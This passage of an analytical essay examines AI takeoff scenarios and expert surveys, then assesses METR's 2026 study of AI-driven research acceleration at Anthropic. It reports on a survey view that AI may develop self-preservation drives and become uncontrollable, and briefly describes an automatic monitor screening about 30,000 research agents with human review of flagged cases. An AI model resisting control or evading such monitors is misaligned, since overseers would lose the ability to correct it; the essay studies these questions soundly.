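Those eight aren't necessarily improbable, since five rows can fill at most five combinations. If we drew five scenarios at random from 16 equally likely combinations, they would fill 4.4 of them on average, so four is about what we would expect with no clustering at all. It would take 54 draws on average to fill all 16.

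Each row is there because a well-known writer argued for it, so the rows aren't a random sample either. A future in which AI changes little and then stalls has no row, perhaps because few people would call it a takeoff. There is also no row for an explosion that follows little change in the world, with no discontinuity and no decisive leader. This would happen if several companies automated their research at about the same time and kept pace with each other. That doesn't seem far-fetched, since Sarma and colleagues report that four companies released major new models within 25 days in late 2025, each briefly taking top positions on benchmarks.

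### Scenarios chosen to differ

Governments and think tanks write scenarios too, usually so officials can test a policy against several futures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five about advanced AI, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. CFG's *The future of AI* sorts them by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control development, and gives each two endings.

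CFG says it began with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept the nine that were most independent of each other. It removed factors that mainly caused or followed from others, which avoids repetition but means the set can't show whether the traits of a takeoff go together. One discarded factor was a "discontinuous take-off", in which a developer goes from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

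CFG then treated each of the nine factors as a yes/no variable, giving 2⁹ = 512 combinations, and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download but nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more for policy. That rule alone removes 128 combinations. If each of the four rules CFG describes removes everything it covers, 210 combinations are left. CFG sorted the rest by hand into about ten stories, merging variations that didn't change what a policymaker would need to decide.

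A set of scenarios made this way will look like separate types even if the possible futures form a continuum. Suppose each possible future were a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. If we drew five at random, the closest two would be about 4 apart on average. Someone trying to choose five different futures would instead pick something like 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and the 25-point gaps would come entirely from that choice.

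CFG calls its scenarios "diverse jumping-off points" and decided against giving them likelihoods. It estimates that the computing power used for the largest training run grows in the first years by a factor of 2.5 a year in Plateau, 3 in Big AI, 3.25 in Diplomacy and Arms Race, and 3.5 in Take-off. CFG chose these rates to suit the scenarios, and could just as easily have written one with a rate of 2.75.

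CFG first assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in acute conflict. Some outside reviewers thought a long, tense rivalry was also possible, so CFG added it as a second, intermediate ending. CFG consulted about twenty experts, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Davidson and Anson Ho, so any resemblance between its faster scenarios and these forecasters' models is not independent support for either.

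Government scenario sets may have the same limitation. According to CFG, the British government used the same method for its 2030 AI scenarios, and Norway had used it to plan its security policy. If those planners also merged similar combinations, their scenarios would look distinct for the same reason as CFG's.

In an April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially ones nobody has prepared for. They compare this to defence planning, where officials prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The advice is good for planners, but following it produces an unrepresentative sample of futures because it excludes mild and familiar ones.

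### Archetypes

The same review groups experts as well as future scenarios. "Scaling maximalists" think more computing power and data will be enough to reach AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. "Paradigm shift advocates" think AGI needs new ideas, and their estimates range from the 2030s to beyond the 2050s. "Economic skeptics" may expect capable AI soon but think it will transform the economy slowly.

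These groups don't lie along one line, because an economic sceptic can agree with either of the other groups about the technology. Sarma and colleagues trace the differences to three disputes: whether present methods are sufficient, whether AI will spread quickly, and whether takeoff will be gradual, rapid or held back by persistent bottlenecks. The first two disputes have two possible answers each and the third has three, which makes twelve possible positions. Their summary has four rows because they split the paradigm shift advocates into a nearer and a more sceptical group.

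Sarma and colleagues call these positions "idealized points along a spectrum, not rigid categories", which seems right. They drew the positions from the literature and did not count how many experts fit each one. They also argue that gradual and rapid takeoff may differ less in practice than they appear to, because in many versions of Davidson's model AI has already transformed the world by the time it reaches human level.

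### Looking for camps

Several studies have collected AI experts' opinions, but the groups they report may come from how the questions were written rather than from the experts' answers. For example, a survey that offers only "slow" and "fast" as options will divide its respondents into two groups even if their views form a continuum.

#### Podcast guests

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said between 2018 and 2026 about AI's risks and effects. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them, and to label each conclusion optimistic, neutral or pessimistic. They then compared opposing arguments to find the contradictions between them.

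On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The neutral share was 8 percent, compared with 34 percent for AI's effects on human relationships. The labels show only which way a conclusion leans, so the split may not reflect two distinct camps. A guest who puts the chance of AI causing human extinction at 20 percent and one who puts it at 95 percent might both count as pessimists. A popular podcast may also favour guests with firm opinions.

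Of the basic disagreements on existential risk, about 40 percent concerned causes, 26 percent forecasts, 19 percent present facts and 11 percent values. In a comparison of the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one basic disagreement was whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Four of their other disagreements depended entirely on that one.

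But people on the same side often had different reasons. Koçak and colleagues found 38 causal mechanisms on one side of the existential risk debate and 32 on the other. Two pessimists may therefore agree about the danger while imagining different takeoffs.

#### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of people who worked or published in machine learning. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints. Some see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see it as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives to preserve itself.

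The evidence for this is that people who agree with one "tool" statement tend to agree with the others, and likewise for "agent" statements. Field groups the statements this way but reports no grouping of the people. Correlations like these can also occur when people's views lie on a continuum. Field linked two statements when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other.

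Many respondents must also have held a belief from each viewpoint. Field found that 43 percent agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, a "tool" belief, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, an "agent" belief. These add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent agreed with both.

The spread of the answers gives another clue. If half the respondents had chosen 1 and half 5, the standard deviation would be 2. If they had spread themselves evenly over all five answers, it would be 1.41. The actual figures for the nine statements lie between 1.03 and 1.32, so respondents did not gather at the two extremes. (They could still have gathered at 2 and 4, which would give a standard deviation of 1.)

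A small group may have produced part of the correlation. AI safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the sample, and most of them came from a fellowship in which Field took part. They disagreed much more than the other experts with the statements that people overstate the risks and that we can always turn AI off. By the formula used in taxometric analysis, that difference alone would create a correlation of about 0.15 between the two statements, even if everyone else's answers were unrelated. The safety researchers may therefore be a real group, but they are a small profession, and the other nine-tenths of experts would still be spread along a range.

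Field also had each respondent read one of four short passages and found that their opinions barely changed, which Field took as support for the idea that their worldviews are robust. But only 87 people, split among the four passages, got past that part of the survey, so a modest change would have been hard to detect.

#### Slow, moderate and rapid

The largest of these studies is the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The average forecast gave a probability of 28 percent to the slow scenario and 23 percent to the rapid one, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one.

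The institute wrote these three categories before anyone answered, so they can't be evidence that opinion falls into three groups. The institute also asked the experts which scenario panel members would choose in 2030 as the best match for reality. A world halfway between moderate and rapid would have to count as one or the other, and a world much faster than "rapid" would still count as rapid. A reader of *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, objected that it had reported the figures as plain probabilities, and the institute said it would correct this.

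An average also doesn't show whether the experts were divided into opposing groups. The 23 percent average for "rapid" could mean that every expert expected 23 percent of the panel to choose it, or that 23 percent of the experts expected the whole panel to choose it and the rest expected nobody to.

The panel's numerical forecasts are more useful because they don't force anyone into a category. Murphy and colleagues attributed 49 percent of the total variation in these forecasts to individual experts' own uncertainty and 51 percent to disagreement between experts.

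These figures limit how separate any camps could be. In the most favourable case, two equal camps would account for all of the disagreement, and everyone within a camp would give the same bell-shaped forecast. The centres of the two forecasts would then be 2 × √(51/49), or about 2.04, standard deviations apart. That is barely above the 2 needed for two peaks, so the dip in the combined forecast would be too shallow to see. Any disagreement within the camps would remove the dip. The 51 percent is an average over many questions, and some individual questions could divide the panel more sharply.

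One question that might have is whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave this a chance above 81 percent and another quarter a chance below 30 percent. The median was 60 percent. The experts disagreed widely, but half of them gave answers between 30 and 81 percent. If the answers had been spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the three figures would have been fairly similar, at 75, 25 and 50 percent.

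Murphy and colleagues also compared computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy, and found only small differences, which were rarely statistically significant. The experts could still fall into camps that cut across professions. To look for such camps, the institute could take each expert's forecasts on ten or so related questions and apply the mixture models or taxometric methods that psychologists use. Its sample of 339 people is about as large as those in some taxometric studies.

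### From camps to futures

Even if that analysis found two clear camps, that wouldn't show there are two kinds of future. People whose beliefs lie on a continuum can reach opposite conclusions when the conclusion depends on a threshold, as in the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

Suppose developers need twelve months to make each new generation of AI safe. An expert who expects fourteen months between generations will conclude that safety work can keep up, and one who expects ten will conclude that it can't. They will sign different open letters and perhaps think of each other as opponents, although their forecasts differ by only four months. Experts would split into two equal camps even if their estimates were spread evenly between four and twenty months.

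What people have read may also affect which camp they are in. In Field's survey, 15 percent of those who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 percent of those less familiar with it. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but people who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about it. Either way, the camps differ partly in what they have read, and that difference is not evidence of how AI research will respond to automation.

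Scenarios and expert opinion also influence each other. Experts answer questions about scenarios that writers have already named, and writers ask those same experts to review their next scenarios. A type of takeoff that nobody has named is therefore unlikely to appear in either the scenarios or the experts' answers.

### Scenarios and camps under the four tests

The traits in these schemes go together to some extent. A few links are true by definition, such as that between Rice's discontinuity and a decisive lead. Others rest on an argument, such as the link between needing better hardware and having more time for economic effects. Experts' beliefs are also correlated, though the correlations in Field's survey may not be strong.

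Sets of chosen scenarios can't show whether intermediate cases are rare, because their writers left out most of those cases. Intermediate views look common among experts in every survey that let them answer with a number. The main evidence that such views are rare is the small share of podcast guests labeled neutral in a study that used three fixed labels.

The groups change easily with the choice of traits. Removing the column for a decisive lead makes Kokotajlo's and Christiano's scenarios identical, and removing the one for an intelligence explosion instead does the same for Christiano's, Hanson's and Drexler's. The panel's three scenarios have a similar weakness. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked panel members when the "rapid" scenario would arrive. That makes the difference between scenarios one of timing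 rather than type, since a world that counts as "moderate" in 2030 might fit the "rapid" description in 2034.

The 2021 project describes two mechanisms that could produce real gaps between types of takeoff. One is a feedback loop strong enough to run away, and the other is a missing part without which AI remains far below human level. Neither depends on anyone having named a scenario after it. Other mechanisms, such as thresholds for action and shared reading, divide experts into camps, but they would do so in the same way even if every speed of takeoff were equally likely.

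## Anthropic in 2026

Scenarios and simulations depend heavily on their makers' assumptions. Studying a company that already uses AI to build better AI comes closer to direct observation. In November 2026 METR published a study of one such company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR examined whether Anthropic's AI was improving faster than before and, if so, how much of the speedup came from AI itself.

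### METR's access

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, figures on computing power, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

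In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR wrote about 100 pages. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

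METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such studies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Although AI companies give it access to their models, this funding makes its findings more independent than anything Anthropic publishes about itself. But readers have to rely on METR's judgement far more than in an ordinary study, and METR's own team disagreed about parts of it.

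### A doubled pace

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI's original index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and that Anthropic's version probably uses a larger set of internal tests. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

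Taking all its evidence together, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A year at 1.3 times the old pace would put Anthropic less than four months ahead of the old trend, and a year at 3 times would put it two years ahead.

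"Well-specified" tasks are those that a program or a language model can grade automatically. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the baseline period, which would exaggerate the speed-up. METR could also have underestimated the speed-up if automating more research tasks is increasing the pace again.

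An average over a year also doesn't show how the pace changed within the year. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points in the year after. The pace could have jumped to 19 points a year immediately and stayed there, or it could have climbed steadily from 10 to 28. Both paths produce the same total, but if the pace climbed steadily, Anthropic would now be improving its models 2.8 times as fast as before and still speeding up.

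Unreleased models greatly affect the result. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7, which METR's newer data raised to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that finished training between July and October. These models continued the faster trend, which rules out a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, with no other change in the rate of progress. thezvi concedes that the released models alone could support that reading.

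Even the jump above trend at Mythos Preview depends on which index is used. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used Anthropic's scores to argue that the company had made more than eight months of normal progress in two. Todd used outside estimates for Epoch AI's own index and found the model roughly on trend.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would therefore be multiplying the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7, the speed-up the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts.

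METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

The staff's estimates of their own productivity are much higher than 1.7. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll in which the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, according to The Indian Express, users of the best internal model estimated about 12 times as much. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. In its own May survey of AI use (METR, 2026), METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, which gave it further reason for doubt. They may have been more cautious because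 they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

Anthropic's contributors produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) inferred from the code figures that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, a personal view that others at METR disagree with.

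A large gain per researcher can go with a much smaller gain for the company. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, and training compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If research compute stays the same, that takes about 7.4 times as much labour, which is between the staff's estimates of 4 and 12. If research compute also triples, it takes three times as much labour.

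Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model to dispute the 80 percent. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, and some of the credit should go to the extra computing power. On that accounting, AI's share falls below half. Roughly, labour gets 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent.

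Both figures could be right, as answers to different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made research more productive, then AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. But a regulator who capped research compute would remove that part, however good the AI was. Tadepalli's accounting seems more useful for placing the case between external and internal takeoff, because it separates what AI can do alone from what it can do with purchased chips.

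### Who leads the work

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research AI performs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, introduced an index based on a scale from Epoch AI. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the levels run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works fully autonomously). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

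By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. That leaves about two thirds at AL3, the middle of the range.

Anthropic's own models rated the work, using Slack messages and other internal records. A model might overrate work done by a similar model, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this kind of risk and the lack of a standard method. Written records may also miss some of what people contribute, such as talking a colleague out of a bad experiment over lunch.

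A gradual change can produce the abrupt-looking rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. Suppose AI's independence varies across pieces of work in a bell curve, and AI "leads" wherever its independence exceeds a fixed level. Moving the whole curve up by 1.7 standard deviations raises the share above that level from 1 percent to 26 percent. Another move of the same size by February 2027 would raise the share to 85 percent, whereas another increase of 25 percentage points would raise it to only 51 percent. We can't tell from the February and August figures which forecast is better.

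### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, objects that people use "recursive self-improvement" for two very different things. In *Iron Makes Iron*, on the blog Hyperdimensional, he calls recursion weak when a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself. For example, smiths used iron tools to make iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. Recursion is strong when a technology can plan and carry out the development of its successor by itself. Ball thinks this has never happened. Even people don't do it, since each generation passes on more knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

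Ball reads METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost no evidence of strong recursion. Part of the argument is that human researchers, Ball suspects, usually specify what METR calls "well-specified tasks", in pursuit of goals that managers have set. This seems to confuse two sets of tasks. METR used the phrase for the tests on which Anthropic's models were improving, and those tests don't show who directs the company's research. But Ball's conclusion doesn't depend on this argument, because Anthropic's staff told METR directly that AI mostly assists them, and Anthropic found no AL5 work.

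The point about computing power is stronger. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic's AI agents use inference compute, the computing used to run finished models. Ball says every leading AI company has expanded its inference compute enormously since METR's baseline period. On this view, the money a company can raise limits how far weak recursion can go.

In the growth equations, AI labour is software efficiency multiplied by the number of chips running the software. If a company's AI labour grows eightfold because its software became twice as efficient and it used four times as many chips, then one of the three doublings came from better AI and two came from spending on more chips. It would be true that AI sped up the research, even though the company paid for most of the speed-up.

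Ball writes that these views are personal, not OpenAI's. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and also uses AI to develop AI, so a ban on weak recursion, which Ball opposes, would hurt it. Ball does support audits, rules to keep humans in control, and placing outside evaluators inside the largest AI companies. Two others who doubted METR's study, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, also work for Anthropic's competitors and spoke for themselves. Some of the doubts were about a lack of rigour, caused largely by the redactions, and readers can judge that objection for themselves.

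One answer to Ball is that weak recursion may be enough to cause the effects people fear from strong recursion. In a May review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. Ball partly agrees, and expects that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than any seen so far, which would increase risks in fields such as cryptography and biology.

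Ball's definitions put strong recursion at the end point of Epoch AI's scale, where AI is fully independent. Everything below that point counts as weak recursion, from iron tools to an AI that plans and runs a month of experiments after reading one paragraph of instructions. Most of Anthropic's work is at the scale's intermediate levels, so it counts as weak.

Reaching full automation can still matter. A car that needs a driver for one minute in every hour may do 98 percent of the driving, but the driver still can't go to sleep. Similarly, if an AI needs people for 1 percent of its research, the research stops when they stop. Full automation removes that control, but it doesn't bring a sharp change in speed, since by Kwa's formula research labour is already 100 times as productive when people do 1 percent of the work and 1,000 times as productive when they do 0.1 percent.

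Human involvement can also be high in one respect and low in another. People at Anthropic choose the research goals but hardly ever approve an individual step. The company had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August, according to Mint. An automatic monitor checked the agents' actions before execution and blocked one decision in 47,000, while people reviewed about 50 high-priority cases a week.

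More independence also doesn't mean stronger feedback. An AI could do all its own research, and progress could still slow because new ideas became too hard to find. Or people could set every goal while each model made the next one arrive sooner. The threshold in the growth equations is therefore separate from the line Ball draws, and a takeoff could cross either one first.

### Google DeepMind

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind had not yet found a significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of the company's production code. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

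In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*).

These statements may not conflict. AI might have begun to help more in the weeks between them. AI can also be a major source of progress without making progress faster. If DeepMind's pace would have fallen by a fifth without AI because ideas were getting harder to find, then AI that kept the pace steady would account for a fifth of the year's gains, even though the index showed no acceleration. And a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

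DeepMind's 88 percent counts code changes, while Anthropic's 26 percent covers many kinds of research work, so the two figures aren't comparable. Still, AI wrote most of the code at both companies, and only one of them had evidence of a doubled pace. The share of code that AI writes is evidently a poor guide to how fast research is moving.

### Outside the laboratories

Much less has changed in the rest of the economy. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37 percent. These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view that use lags well behind ability. But they are poor measures of how deeply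 firms use AI, because a firm that drafts emails with it and one that has automated its accounts both count as users.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about 12 times the figure for a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). Revenue grew about 47 percent from the second quarter to the third, down from about 144 percent the quarter before. The company also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

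Four such quarters would bring in $68 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone would then be in the range where takeoff speed depends on investors' expectations, according to the LessWrong commenter who linked the speed to AI revenue. Investors clearly expect much more revenue, or they would not finance commitments on that scale.

### Where the case falls

| Scheme | Towards one type | Towards the other | Position |
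|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow | The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in a year | World output still grows at an ordinary rate | Faster than before, but too early for the doubling test |
| Continuous or discontinuous | Mythos Preview stood out on Anthropic's index | Later models kept up the faster pace | A change of slope, perhaps with a small step |
| External or internal | Chips, money and customers come from outside | AI shares in most of the research, and the best models stay inside for months | Between the two |
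| Feedback loops | AI does part of the work in the software loop | People still direct most of it, and hardware comes from other firms | A partial software loop |
| Weak or strong recursion | No work is fully autonomous | Claude leads about a quarter of the work | Weak, some way up the scale |

Two years of progress in one is slower than the three years in one that Davidson and Houlden used as their lower mark, and their simulation starts only after AI has replaced every researcher. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" due to AI. Shortly before METR's study appeared, the company disclosed that it might be about to meet that threshold, while the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought it already had. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk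 from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Careful people with similar information often disagree in this way when a case is close to a threshold on a continuum.

The discontinuity is small by historical standards. A year of progress at 1.9 times the old rate puts Anthropic 0.9 years ahead of trend, whereas the largest jumps AI Impacts found in past technologies equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Anthropic also needed several models to get 0.9 years ahead.

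Anthropic may come to depend more on the rest of the economy even as AI takes over more of its research. Epoch AI points out that the leading companies have been able to expand their computing power faster than the world total has grown because they still use only a modest share of it. That share may become much larger within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total chip production. Speeding up chip production would require dramatic changes in the economy.

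The position on feedback loops is the least certain. More automation can double the pace even when returns to research are not above the threshold, so a doubled pace is not proof that they are. Suppose a company goes from automating none of its research tasks to automating 80 percent. Its labour becomes five times as productive by Kwa's formula, and its software then improves 2.4 times as fast by Greenblatt's equation, with no extra computing. If returns are below the threshold and automation stops there, the pace will decline again as ideas get harder to find. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns or of bottlenecks that would stop progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

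### Why one case is not enough

Of the four tests, Anthropic's case bears most directly on whether traits go together, and here they did not. Progress sped up a great deal, but there was no large jump, people were still in charge, and the company depended heavily on outside money. Someone who knew only that AI had doubled the pace of research at a leading company might have guessed wrong about any of these. The case also does badly on the test of changing the measure, since Mythos Preview is a jump on one index and ordinary on another.

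Finding a developer where AI leads a quarter of the work doesn't show whether intermediate cases are rare. Any developer that goes from no automation to full automation must pass through that stage, whether or not its progress later runs away. Similarly, a child who measures 150 centimetres might stop growing at 160 or reach 190, so the measurement doesn't show that most adults are of middling height.

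The differences between types may also be too small to see this early. A takeoff slightly below the growth threshold takes only 26 percent longer to grow tenfold than one slightly above it. METR's range for the speed-up, 1.3 to 3, is much wider than that.

The most informative measurement would be how fast Anthropic's models improve relative to its research compute. If their improvement kept accelerating after Anthropic's compute stopped growing, the software loop would be sustaining itself, and Anthropic's case would be moving towards an internal takeoff and a software explosion. If progress slowed soon after the supply of new chips fell, that would support Ball and Tadepalli's view of the importance of compute and capital. Anthropic says it wants to publish how it allocates its compute, which would help if it separates experiments, training and running agents.

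On Epoch AI's scale, the share at AL5 matters more than the share at AL4, because Claude could lead all of the work and still need a supervisor for every task. A sign of a move towards strong recursion would be AI identifying, planning, testing and deploying work without being asked, and especially choosing what to research next. McCandlish's full statement, in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), cites METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, so it would be significant if AI began to do so.

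For the external end, the figures to watch are McKinsey's 37 percent and output growth. If both rose sharply while people still directed AI research, the economy would be changing before any intelligence explosion, as Christiano expected in 2018. If both stayed flat while the gap between Anthropic's internal and released models grew from months of progress to what used to take years, most people would have little warning of what the internal models could do.
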